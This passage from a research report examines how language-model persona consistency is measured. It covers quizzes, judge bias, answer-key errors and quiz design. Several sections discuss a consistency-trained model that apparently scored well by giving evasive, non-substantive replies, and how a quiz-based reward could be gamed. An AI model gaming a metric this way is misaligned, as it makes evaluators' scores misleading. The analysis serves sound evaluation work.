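But this doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B missed one quiz question in five in open chat. The biography was in its context, and a model of that size can find a job or a home town in a page of text. More likely causes are wrong answer keys, grading mistakes, and questions about behaviour that have several defensible answers. If the key is wrong for one question in ten, even a model that never leaves character will score only about 0.9. Such faults would also explain why the quiz scores are so close together. Going from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 70-billion one raised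 the score by 0.10 in open chat and 0.05 for students, and did not change it for patients.

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the mismatch differently. In open chat, they found that the prompt-to-line and line-to-line checks usually agreed on whether a line was consistent, while the quiz agreed with them less often. They conclude that a conversation can be coherent on the surface while the character's beliefs are unstable. However, the pass rates alone explain part of this result. In open chat, 95.5% of Mistral's lines passed the prompt-to-line check and 98.4% passed the line-to-line check, so the two checks must agree on at least 93.9% of lines, even if their failures are unrelated. If only 79.3% of lines pass the quiz, it can agree with the prompt-to-line check on at most 83.8%.

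### Longer conversations

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran conversations of 200 and 300 lines with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral. They report that as conversations got longer, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell while line-to-line consistency rose. They attribute this to characters who have drifted continuing to produce lines that fit their earlier drifted ones. Llama's quiz score fell along with its prompt-to-line consistency.

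The figures for each setting are less uniform. These are the prompt-to-line scores of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Lines in the conversation | Student | Patient | Open chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.848 | 0.738 | 0.488 |
| 20 | 0.798 | 0.680 | 0.609 |
| 40 | 0.823 | 0.638 | 0.665 |
| 60 | 0.829 | 0.571 | 0.714 |

Only the patients got steadily worse, and their decline was probably steeper than it looks, because the score for a long conversation includes its early lines. A patient speaks 30 times in a 60-line conversation. If the first five of those lines scored 0.738, as in the short conversations, the other 25 averaged about 0.54.

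In open chat, the score rose as conversations got longer, but this doesn't necessarily mean the characters improved. Ethan, for example, failed only on his first two lines. If all his later lines had been as general as his last three, his score would have risen from 0.6 after five lines to 0.93 after thirty, even though he was still talking about the wrong employer. Strangers introduce themselves at the start of a conversation, so factual mistakes are most likely to appear there.

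A quiz avoids this problem because its questions stay the same. However, the published quiz results are broken down by length but not by setting, so it is unknown whether the score rose or fell in open chat.

### What training on the lines changed

The researchers trained Llama separately for each setting. The model first learned to imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then went through reinforcement learning with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The same measure also provided the results:

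| Setting | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

In open chat, nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. The example conversations came from all three small models, so Llama was partly learning to talk like Gemma and Mistral, which already scored much higher. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute Llama's lower scores partly to its dialogue being more varied and complex than Mistral's. Some of the gain may therefore have come from Llama saying simpler things that are harder to get wrong.

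Reinforcement learning produced the main improvement for students and patients. The patients' score still fell as conversations got longer, but by much less, from 0.95 in 10-line conversations to 0.88 in 60-line ones.

The researchers published no quiz scores for the trained models, but they had GPT-4o-mini rate ten conversations from each setting for general quality. The trained patients received 85% for clarity but only 40% for adapting to the other speaker and 35% for informativeness. The low ratings raise the possibility that the model became more consistent partly by making fewer specific claims, although a guarded patient isn't supposed to be very informative and there are no ratings from before the training to compare with.

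### Chained questions

Kim and colleagues tested that possibility more directly, including on the model that Abdulhai and colleagues had trained. They object to asking separate questions because a model can answer them from its profile. They based the structure of their own test, PICon, on a declassified 1954 CIA report about how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities.

A session begins with ten standard survey questions about topics such as year of birth, education, work and children. GPT-5 then asks 40 more questions, each based on the character's earlier answers. If the character has a job, GPT-5 asks for the company, then the job title, the manager's name, the location of the office and the route to work. At the end, it repeats the ten opening questions.

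During the session, a second model picks out names that can be looked up, such as that of a university course. GPT-5 searches the web for each one and asks the character to confirm that the search found the right thing. Gemini-2.5-Flash later decides whether the search results support or refute what the character claimed.

Chained questions can expose contradictions among details that a character makes up as it answers. A quiz doesn't cover these details. One character named a spouse, later said the spouse had died in October 2004, and then said their marriage certificate was dated June 2018. The contradiction appears only when all three answers are taken together.

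The internal score combines two measures:

internal score = 2 × S × N / (S + N)

The score is the harmonic mean of S, the share of replies that give a substantive answer, and N, the share that contradict nothing the character has already said. This average is low if either number is low, so a character who answers every question with "I'd rather not say" scores zero, even though it never contradicts itself.

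Kim and colleagues put 63 people through the same interview, along with ten personas from each of eight systems. These are some of the results:

| Who answered | Substantive replies (S) | Replies without contradiction (N) | Internal score | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas, on Gemini-3-Flash | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
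| Twin 2K 500, on Gemini-3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Model trained by Abdulhai and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter, also fine-tuned | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

### Evasive answers

The model trained for consistency contradicted itself slightly less often than the people did. But it gave a substantive answer to only one question in five, and many of its replies were irrelevant. A check that counts only contradictions would give it an excellent score. A multiple-choice quiz might too, because the model only has to pick one of five answers and has little opportunity to be evasive.

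It gave the same answer to repeated questions only 14% of the time, which seems to conflict with its record of hardly ever contradicting itself. This is probably because a reply that ignores the question doesn't match the earlier answer but doesn't contradict anything either. Some of the changes were real, though. In one of the three systems that did worst on repeated questions, a character's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944. When Kim and colleagues asked the opening questions again in a new session, the trained model's answers matched only 31% of the time, so the length of the interview wasn't the only cause.

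These results don't show that training on prompt-to-line consistency made the model evasive. The model is small and had learned to write short lines in a single setting, and none of the three settings was an interrogation. Five of the other seven systems ran on Gemini-3-Flash, a much stronger model. Kim and colleagues didn't test the original Llama on the same personas, which would have been the most useful comparison. The other fine-tuned system, OpenCharacter, did even worse, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt both.

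Evasion isn't limited to small models, though. On Gemini-3-Flash, the five persona systems' shares of substantive replies ranged from 0.38 to 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the human participants. Four of the systems contradicted themselves less often than people did, so people were more consistent in this test mainly because they answered more of the questions.

An evasive reply is out of character for some personas but not others. Few persona descriptions include a manager's name, so a model asked for one must invent it or avoid the question. Alex might well refuse to give a stranger his route to work, especially since GPT-5's instructions are to treat the other speaker as an impostor. The human participants knew in advance what kind of questions to expect and received $30 for answering.

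In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues took one persona from each system and asked it questions on a single topic, such as the character's job. Some personas gave fewer real answers. Others, including the one from Character.ai, kept answering but contradicted themselves more. Personas with broad, structured profiles did best. Long questioning therefore partly tests how much detail the persona description contains.

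PICon also can't replace a persona quiz, because it never compares the answers with the persona description. Kim and colleagues designed it this way so that it would work on commercial systems whose descriptions are secret. If Ethan insisted for 50 questions that he worked for a search-and-rescue non-profit, and named a real one, he could get a very high score.

### Direct questions and free text

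Giving a model the same persona in both conditions is a fairer way to test whether direct questions make it look better at staying in character than it is. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* with 15 personas, each defined by a single phrase such as "extroverted", "close-minded" or "neither agreeable nor disagreeable". The models answered open interview questions based on a personality questionnaire, and wrote essays and social media posts.

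GPT-4o rated every sentence that showed the relevant trait on a scale from 1 to 5. A sentence counted as correct if its rating fell in the third of the scale that matched the persona. These are the shares of correct sentences when GPT-4o also played the characters:

| Persona | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on the trait, such as open-minded | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
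| In the middle | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low on the trait, such as close-minded | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| **All personas** | **0.73** | **0.58** | **0.52** |

For the first group, which consists mostly of pleasant traits, the interview scores predicted the scores on other texts well. For the low group, they greatly overstated how well the model stayed in character elsewhere. The close-minded persona got 79% of its interview sentences right but only 26% in essays and 23% in posts. An interview question such as "Do you have a rich vocabulary?" asks about the trait directly, while a request for an essay lets the model return to its usual open-minded manner. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have the same difficulty with impolite or long-winded characters.

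Shin and colleagues also show how a single score for a whole text can hide a failure. Their example is a persona who is neither introverted nor extroverted. One essay describes an unremarkable day in an even tone, while another swings between excitement about friends and a sudden wish to be alone. Both essays are neutral on average, even though no sentence in the second is neutral.

Two studies of simulated people with ADHD compared the characters' self-descriptions with their behaviour in the same conversations. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-ratings hardly changed from early to late turns, while observers' ratings of how strongly the characters expressed the persona declined. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern in unscripted conversations. In scripted conversations, where the prompts were explicitly relevant to the task, the decline in observers' ratings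 almost disappeared, and it was 97% smaller for simulated students with pronounced ADHD.

The model apparently still had access to the persona, which kept showing when the prompts set a clear task. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* likewise cautions that a lower observer rating doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten the persona. A probe question is also an explicit prompt, and it asks about the character directly, so the model can keep answering the quiz correctly while the character fades from the surrounding conversation.

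Answers to direct questions don't always stay stable, however. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut dialogues of more than 100 rounds at ten points and asked the model about the character's life and expertise after each cut. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer, and the models' answers won fewer of these comparisons as the dialogues got longer. Answers to open personality questions also became less like the character's and more like those the same model gave with no persona. The difference from the ADHD studies may be due to the much longer dialogues or to the use of open answers instead of self-ratings.

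Even so, the models' ordinary replies drifted out of character faster in practical conversations than in interviews, while their answers to the questions about the character got worse at about the same rate in both. A tester with only those answers would have known that the characters were fading, but not that practical tasks made it worse. The comparison is rough, because the replies and the answers were scored differently and the judge chose the same answer as a human grader in only 72% of 50 comparisons.

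This also limits how far the results of Abdulhai and colleagues apply to other uses. Their simulated patients talk about themselves, and their simulated strangers get to know each other, so most of the conversation reminds the model of its character. A model playing a customer who spends an hour comparing laptops gets far fewer reminders.

### If the quiz were the reward

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that future work could train a model on all three consistency measures together. The quiz's effect would depend on which text the reward is based on. If it is based on the quiz answers, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to look in the description whenever a multiple-choice question appears. The quiz score would then rise towards the limit set by faulty answer keys, but the conversation might not change at all.

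If the reward goes to the character's previous line instead, the open-book answers give little guidance. Having an outside reader answer from the transcript would fix this, because the reader couldn't answer if the character had been evasive. The model would then learn to reveal more about itself, but the reward would also encourage it to keep restating its description.

Behavioural questions carry a different risk. If the answer key accepts only one of the ways Alex could deflect a compliment, training will gradually remove the others. His score will improve, but he will become less like a person because he will react to every compliment in the same way.

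Two recent training methods avoid some of these problems. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards a model for finding the relevant facts about its character in its reasoning before it replies. A quiz also prompts the model to look up facts, but here the lookup happens during the conversation and can improve the reply. The method improved factual accuracy and consistency of memory on a role-playing benchmark. Liao and colleagues reward knowledge of the persona along with style and basic conversational ability, such as understanding what the other speaker wants. This reward would penalize the irrelevant replies that PICon exposed.

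If Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model on all three of their measures, none would be left for an independent check. To find out whether the model had improved, they would need a fourth measure, such as chained questions or the judgement of people who read the conversations.

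## Can a model be trusted to write the questions, the key and the grades?

When one model writes the questions and the key and also grades the answers, as Llama-3.1-70B does for Abdulhai and colleagues, it can distort the score in four ways:

| Problem | Example from a quiz about Alex | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy or narrow questions | All five questions are about his job and his dislike of praise | Higher for every model |
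| Errors in the key | The key lists him as a software engineer | Lower for models that answer correctly |
| Shared assumptions | The question writer and the answering model both assume that a man with imposter syndrome would never seek promotion | Higher for models with the same assumption |
| Favouritism in grading | The judge passes a vague answer because it resembles the judge's own writing | Higher for the judge model and its relatives |

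A quiz that is merely too easy may still rank two models correctly. Shared assumptions and favouritism are more serious for comparisons because they help some models more than others, which can change the ranking.

### Easy and narrow questions

A model that writes a test item together with its answer tends to produce easier items. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found this with translation tests. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara for translation into English. The texts were easier to translate when the model wrote a reference translation at the same time than when it wrote only the text. On an automatic scale where lower is better, the score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7, but for Claude's it fell only from 4.1 to 3.9.

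The persona quiz has the same arrangement, which matters little for factual questions. But a judge that has to write the answer key for a behavioural question may choose a situation with an obvious answer, such as someone praising Alex's work.

A model asked for varied texts may still write similar ones. The prompt in the translation study asked for a range of topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics were different. When Samuel and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the personas for PersonaGym, they found that beyond 200, new personas overlapped too much with the old ones. Of the 50 personas they print, nine come from Sydney and eight love hiking.

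Their question-writing prompt at least asks for "challenging multi-step questions" and includes a human-written description of what makes a good question for each task. Abdulhai and colleagues' prompt does neither.

### Errors in the key

Suppose a quiz has 100 questions with five options each, and the key is wrong on ten questions. A model that answers 95% of all questions correctly will get about 85.5 points on the 90 questions the key has right. On the other ten, it will usually give the right answer and lose the point. If its mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, it will match a wrong key only about once in 80 such questions, which adds roughly 0.1 points. Its score is therefore about 86%.

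A second model also answers 95% of the 90 sound questions correctly, but it makes the same mistake as the key on all of the other ten:

| | Share of answers that are really correct | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes unrelated to those in the key | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Repeats every mistake in the key | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The worse model scores ten points higher on the quiz. A model that is actually correct 95% of the time couldn't score 0.96 on this quiz, because even if all five of its mistakes matched mistakes in the key, it would score 0.95.

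Models do repeat their own mistakes in this way. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven language models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then gave every model every test. To allow for differences in difficulty, the study divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven. On this scale, where 1 is average, models scored 0.103 higher on their own mathematics tests than on a test written by people, and 0.058 higher on their own language tests.

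The researchers then tested three possible causes. They measured the effect of wrong keys by having each model answer the questions that people had written, and the effect of wording by having each model rephrase those questions. They measured the effect of question choice by having OpenAI's o3-mini, as a stand-in for human experts, reword and answer the questions each model had written.

| Cause of the advantage | Mathematics | Language |
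|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys that the model repeats | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Wording | 15% | 9% |

The separate effects add up to more than the total advantage, so these shares are approximate. But wrong keys were clearly the main cause in both subjects.

Factual questions in a persona quiz should have fewer wrong answer keys than mathematics questions, because the judge only has to copy the answers. Behavioural questions are closer to mathematics questions in this respect.

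### Shared assumptions

In one question, a colleague urges Alex to apply for a senior post. In the answer key, he holds back because others are better qualified. But Alex could also apply and still fit his description, because arguing with his colleague would mean discussing his abilities, which he hates even more than filling in a form.

Language models learn from much of the same text, and many stories and articles about imposter syndrome feature people who turn down opportunities. If the question writer and the answering model have both learned this pattern, the answer will match the key. A model that gave Alex the less typical but defensible reaction would lose the point. The quiz would then partly measure how closely the answering model's idea of a man like Alex matches the question writer's.

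Someone who compares the key with the description can spot a wrong job title but not this problem, because here the key fits the description. Repeating the quiz doesn't help either, since both models are likely to give the same answer again.

### Favouritism in grading

Even with good questions and a sound key, a judge may be too generous to its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied verdicts much like those in a persona quiz, where the judge decides whether an answer meets one stated criterion. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. For each of 12 judges, they calculated

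self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failed answers / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failed answers

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On simple instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two of the results were statistically significant. On programming tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although it graded 97% of all cases correctly.

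Favouritism may not fully explain that figure. A model that misunderstands a programming problem when it writes the code will probably repeat the mistake when it grades the code, just as a model does when it takes a quiz whose answer key it got wrong.

The researchers also used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by people. There, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and it was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. The same probably applies to a persona quiz, since a judge has little room for favouritism when the key is "IT technician" but much more when it has to decide whether a reaction sounds like Alex.

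Judges can also favour models from their own family, meaning those the same developer released under the same name. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer those models' answers for being better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers from four families of open models, and no model judged its own answers.

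For example, Qwen's answers received an average of 0.620 points from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other three judges, where 1 means that the judge always preferred them. The difference, 7.6 percentage points, is the family preference. A simpler method compares a judge's ratings of models from its own family with its ratings of other models. That method gave 16 points for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest overall, and about zero for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. The first method gave 7.6 points for Yi as well. By that method, Gemma had the largest preference, at 8.4 points, and Llama 3.1 the smallest, at 3.4.

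Text from their own model family was also more predictable to the judges, and this statistically accounted for much of their preference for it. This suggests that a judge may reward a familiar style without identifying who wrote the answer.

The figure for Llama 3.1 is the most relevant here because Abdulhai and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to grade characters played by the 8-billion one. Other studies found little favouritism in Llama judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Llama judge favoured its own family by 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own family than other judges were. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families after controlling for quality, but Llama judges didn't. On HealthBench, two Llama 4 models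 were less likely to pass their own failed answers than those of other models.

These results don't carry over to other judges. In *UDA* (2025), some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, and others rated theirs up to 38% lower.

### When the judge takes its own quiz

Abdulhai and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen3-32B on 30 conversations, and Llama wrote and graded the quiz that it took. Llama scored higher than Qwen on the quiz in all three settings, by 0.02 for students, 0.004 for patients and 0.05 in open chat. Llama also graded prompt-to-line consistency, for which it wrote no questions, and scored higher than Qwen only for patients.

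An advantage from writing the quiz would produce this pattern. But the quiz scores varied a lot between conversations, with standard deviations of about 0.15, so even the largest gap could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the judge's family, also had the lowest quiz score of the three small models in every setting, so any benefit from being related to the judge was too small to lift it above the other two.

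The translation study better shows how much a model can gain from both writing and grading a test. Each of the three models ranked the translations of all three. When a model wrote the texts and an independent program graded the translations, the model's translations ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher than on the other models' tests. When the model also did the grading, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Averaged over four languages, each model came first on its own test.

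The effect was strongest in languages that the models write poorly, where they repeat a few patterns. It would probably be smaller in an English-language quiz.

### Can a judge recognise a personality?

A judge grading open answers to behavioural questions has to distinguish a reply that is in character from one that is merely sensible. Li and colleagues tested how well judges do this in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (August 2026). Each judge read a personality or character profile, a conversation and a reply, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the reply fit the profile.

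The researchers arranged the replies in groups, each with one correct match. In the easy groups, the judge rated the same reply twice, once with the right profile and once with its opposite, such as open-minded and closed-minded. In the hard groups, the wrong matches involved a different trait. For example, when a friend congratulates someone on finishing a book, the reply written for an agreeable person praises the friend's selflessness and kindness, while the one written for an extravert proposes dinner and drinks that night. Other groups used characters such as Pinocchio and had one reply in character and three out of character.

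A judge succeeded only if it gave the correct match a higher score than every other item in the group:

| Judge | Easy groups | Hard groups | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 45–47% | 69–73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94–95% | 41% | 70–73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80–81% | 27–29% | 53–61% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 4–18% | 19–21% |
| People | 98% | 75% | 87% |

The ranges cover two prompts, one of which told the judge to consider the character's aims, attitude and style before scoring.

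The hard groups make the judges look worse than they are, because a tie for first place counts as a failure and ties are common on a five-point scale. This explains how Llama 3.1 could do worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three items. The comparison with people may also be uneven. People rated 50 groups of each kind, and a score of 75% would mean 37.5 correct groups, so their ties may have counted as half a point.

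A fairer measure compares the correct match with one wrong item at a time and gives both the model and people half a point for a tie. On this measure, GPT-5.4 got 79% of the hard comparisons right and people got 90.5%, so the model still made about twice as many errors.

Some wrong matches in the hard groups may also be in character, since an agreeable person may well invite a friend to dinner. But people gave the correct matches an average score of 4.2 and the wrong ones 2.2, whereas many of the judge models gave high scores to both.

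A judge that is too generous to plausible replies would raise the scores on behavioural questions and make it harder to tell good models from bad ones. If Alex answered a compliment with a warm, fluent thank-you, such a judge might give him a 4. Scores also shifted noticeably when Li and colleagues replaced the five-point scale with a seven-point one, so scores from quizzes with different scales aren't directly comparable.

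### What people checked in the original study

Abdulhai and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with people's. This is how often they agreed:

| Measure | Open chat | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line consistency | 74.55% | 90.00% | 88.18% |
| Line-to-line consistency | 94.32% | 89.77% | 89.77% |
| Quiz | 49.60% | 71.86% | 78.18% |

Agreement was lowest on the quiz in every setting, and in open chat it was about chance level. The paper concludes that the judge is more reliable than human raters because, overall, it agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. On the quiz, however, people agreed with each other 74.55% of the time, while the judge agreed with them only 66.5% of the time, averaged over the three settings.

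It isn't clear what these percentages measure. The researchers recruited about thirty people online and gave them 75 items to rate. Each item had a character's description, the conversation so far and one line from that character. The raters scored the line from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and the researchers counted 4 or more as consistent. The paper doesn't describe anyone reading a probe question, checking a key or grading a quiz answer.

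If people rated only the character's lines, the bottom row of the table compares those ratings with the judge's grades on quiz answers. Low agreement would then be unsurprising and wouldn't show that the judge grades badly, because a model can say something out of character and then correctly answer a question about its job. Nor would high agreement have shown that the keys were right. The paper does report a separate figure for how well people agreed with each other on the quiz, which suggests that the raters did something specific to it, but it doesn't explain what.

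The paper's text and table also give different agreement figures. In the text, the judge and the human raters agreed 76.73% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.400, while the table gives 80.03% and 0.552. For agreement among the human raters, the text gives 69.16% and a kappa of 0.063, and the table gives 72.91% and 0.303. The paper doesn't explain the differences.

For the quiz in open chat, the table lists 49.60% agreement and a kappa of 0.504, which can't both come from the same set of verdicts. Kappa corrects for chance, so it can't be higher than the raw agreement. With only two possible verdicts, the agreement expected by chance in Fleiss' kappa is at least 50%, so an observed agreement of 49.60% would give a kappa below zero. Perhaps the researchers calculated kappa for the judge and all the human raters together, in which case it would mostly reflect how well the people agreed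 with each other.

The human check therefore gives reasonable support to the two measures based on lines, but very little to the quiz.

### Swapping the question writer and the grader

Samuel and colleagues tested whether PersonaGym's scores depend on its use of GPT-4o as both question writer and judge. For 25 of the 200 personas, they had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B write 1,250 questions each. GPT-4.1 answered all the questions, and the three question writers and GPT-4.5 graded its answers. The researchers found no significant differences between the combinations of question writer and judge, and concluded that relying on GPT-4o had introduced minimal bias.

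If GPT-4o had written much easier questions than the other two, or graded much more generously, this test would probably have revealed it. The result is also some evidence against a strong family preference, because the two graders from OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.1, also an OpenAI model, significantly higher scores than the other graders did. But with only 25 personas, the test could easily have missed a preference as small as those Awuni and colleagues measured.

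The test can't show whether the choice of question writer affects how models rank, because only GPT-4.1 answered the questions. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, might do especially well on questions it wrote, but it never answered any. Samuel and colleagues point out that no model graded its own answers, but in their main study, seven of the ten models tested belonged to the same family as one of the two judges.

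Swapping models also can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. If the three question writers share the same stereotype of a doctor from Tokyo, their questions will be equally easy for a model that plays the stereotype. PersonaGym generates its sample answers for each score only once per question, so all four graders presumably compared the replies with the same samples, and could agree with one another even if those samples were poor.

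In one of the printed examples, two judge models agree with each other but not with the human graders. The persona is a 22-year-old writer from London who enjoys painting, and the task is to describe a favourite picture to a friend who missed a gallery opening. Llama-2-13B replied in slangy, breathless language, including "Ugh, I can't even". GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B gave this an average of 4.5 out of 5 (one gave it a 4 and the other a 5), while the human graders gave it a 2.

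People preferred the reply from Llama-2-70B, which began with "Hey there, mate!", and gave it a 3. The judge models gave it a 4, their lowest score of the three. The human graders may have been applying a stereotype about how Londoners talk. Even so, two judge models from different companies gave almost the same score to a reply that people considered largely out of character.

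## How should a persona quiz be designed so that its score means something?

A tester can avoid many of these problems by checking the questions in advance, running the same quiz under other conditions, and asking enough questions to tell a real difference from chance. The statistical methods are well established in language model testing and in older fields, but applying them to a persona quiz is partly inference, as are several of the checks on the questions. Alex's description is short enough to serve as an example of the whole process.

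### Writing questions for each claim

The tester first lists the separate claims in the description, so that the questions cover all of it. Alex's description contains six, not counting his name. The tester then writes a factual question for each claim and, where possible, a behavioural one. Unanswerable questions are about related details that the description leaves out.

| Claim | Factual question | Behavioural question | Unanswerable question |
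|---|---|---|---|
| He is 34 | How old are you? | None | When is your birthday? |
| He is an IT technician | What do you do for a living? | None | Which company do you work for? |
| He has severe imposter syndrome | Which condition do you have? | A colleague urges you to apply for a senior post. What do you do? | How old were you when it began? |
| He puts his achievements down to luck | What do you put your successes down to? | You fix a fault that had stumped the whole team. How do you explain it? | What was your last lucky break? |
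| He plays his achievements down | How do you talk about your achievements? | You have to write a review of your own year. How do you describe your best project? | What was your last big project? |
| He avoids praise and deflects compliments | What do you do when someone compliments you? | Your team plans a party to thank you. What do you do? | Who last paid you a compliment? |

The first two claims have no behavioural question. Being 34 or repairing computers doesn't determine how a man acts, so a question that assumed they did would test a stereotype.

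The quiz designer has to decide what counts as a good answer to a question that the persona description can't answer. Xiao and colleagues treated any invented detail as an error. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), which tested a simulated counselling client, also included such questions, but it aimed for replies that fit the persona and stayed consistent throughout the conversation. That aim suits a simulated patient like Alex better.

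A tester who offers "not enough information" as an option should leave it out of the behavioural questions. Alex's description doesn't mention a thank-you party, for example, so a model that reads the description literally could justifiably choose that option every time.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changes a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to accept being shut down. He reviewed every question before use, and two of his criteria also apply to persona quizzes. No reasonable reviewer should dispute the right answer, and a question shouldn't require an action that the model can't perform in a chat. For example, Alex can't walk out of a party in a chat, so the tester asks what he would do.

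### Checking the answer key

Next, a second model or a person answers the questions from the description alone, and the tester drops every question where their answer differs from the answer key. SimulateBench used human checking. Using a second model is this report's inference from the same idea.

If the key is wrong on 10% of the draft questions and the reader independently errs on 10%, the two will agree on the same wrong answer for only about one in 400 questions with five options. Dropping the questions on which they disagree removes nearly a fifth of the draft, and about half of those questions had a sound key, but only 0.3% of the remaining keys are wrong. If the reader instead repeats half of the question writer's mistakes, nearly 6% of the remaining keys are wrong. The reader should therefore come from a different model family, and a person should read the behavioural questions,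 where models are most likely to share assumptions.

In Alex's quiz, the question about the senior post might fail this check, since applying would also fit his description.

The filter also makes the quiz easier, because it keeps the questions with obvious answers. Having several people answer the behavioural questions shows roughly how high a score can reasonably go. If people who have read the description match the key 85% of the time, a model that scores 85% is doing as well as they are.

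### Comparison runs

The tester then gives the same quiz under four other conditions:

| Run | What the model receives | What the run reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | The questions alone | Questions that a model can answer without knowing Alex |
| Different persona | A description of a 52-year-old sales manager who loves praise | Keyed answers that would suit almost anyone |
| Description removed | The conversation and the questions | How much of the score depends on looking facts up |
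| Options shuffled | The usual prompt, with the options in a new order | A preference for certain positions in the list |

The question about the fault might fail the first of these runs. The correct answer is that Alex happened to look in the right place, but a model with no persona might choose the same answer because assistants tend to be modest. In that case, a correct answer wouldn't show that the model was staying in character as Alex.

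In the second run, the tester grades the sales manager's answers against Alex's answer key. If the sales manager also stays away from the thank-you party, the question doesn't distinguish him from Alex. Li and colleagues used the same kind of contrast in *MatrAIx*.

Shuffling the answer options is a simple precaution, because a model that tends to choose the second option will score too high if the correct answer is usually second. The order of the questions can matter too. Kim and colleagues repeated their opening questions in a new session, with the order shuffled and the model always choosing the most likely next word. The model trained by Abdulhai and colleagues gave matching answers only 15% of the time, compared with 95% for a persona system called DeepPersona.

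A tester studying drift also needs to quiz the model before the conversation and to separate the effect of the conversation's content from that of its length. *ContextEcho* compares each real session with meaningless filler text of the same length and number of turns. If Alex's score falls just as far after 60 lines of filler, the therapist's sympathy didn't cause the drop.

Choosing questions by their results is also a problem because some will have looked good by chance. Kaplan chose two kinds of behaviour for his main study after they changed clearly in a preliminary run, and he wrote new questions for both. One of the changes was about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run but 12 with the new questions. A tester should likewise select questions using one set of runs and calculate the score from another. Every model should also get the same final list, since dropping different questions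 for each would make the scores hard to compare.

### Asking without reminding

Asking Alex about his job may remind the model that it is playing Alex. Leins and colleagues tested a two-sentence reminder that told the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflected it. Adding a few of these reminders to a 28-turn conversation lowered the rate of drift by 22–27%. A quiz question may have a weaker effect because it doesn't tell the model to stay in character, but a quiz after every line would interrupt the conversation far more often than those reminders did. The idea that quiz questions act as reminders is an inference. A tester could check it by running some conversations with the questions and others without them.

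The quiz should use a copy of the conversation so that its questions don't alter the original. *ContextEcho* copies a session at a chosen point, asks the copy one question and then discards the copy. However, the question directs the model to the relevant part of the persona description.

Copies also complicate the unanswerable questions. If Alex invents an employer in a copy, the name disappears when the tester discards the copy, so a different name ten lines later wouldn't contradict anything in the conversation. To test whether he remembers his inventions, the tester has to ask about details he has already mentioned in the original conversation, or have the therapist ask the unanswerable question there.

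The model should also answer the quiz with the same reasoning setting as in the conversation. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the one trained on mostly harmful advice gave 1.2 percentage points fewer acceptable answers to questions about self-interest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. Something similar could happen with a persona, because reasoning lets the model consult the description before it answers.

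### Correcting for guessing

The correction for guessing that lowered Alex's invented score from 0.73 to 0.67 also applies to published scores. In open chat, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.752 on the quiz of Abdulhai and colleagues, which corrects to (0.752 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.69. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used the same correction until 2016, deducting a quarter point for each wrong answer to a five-option question.

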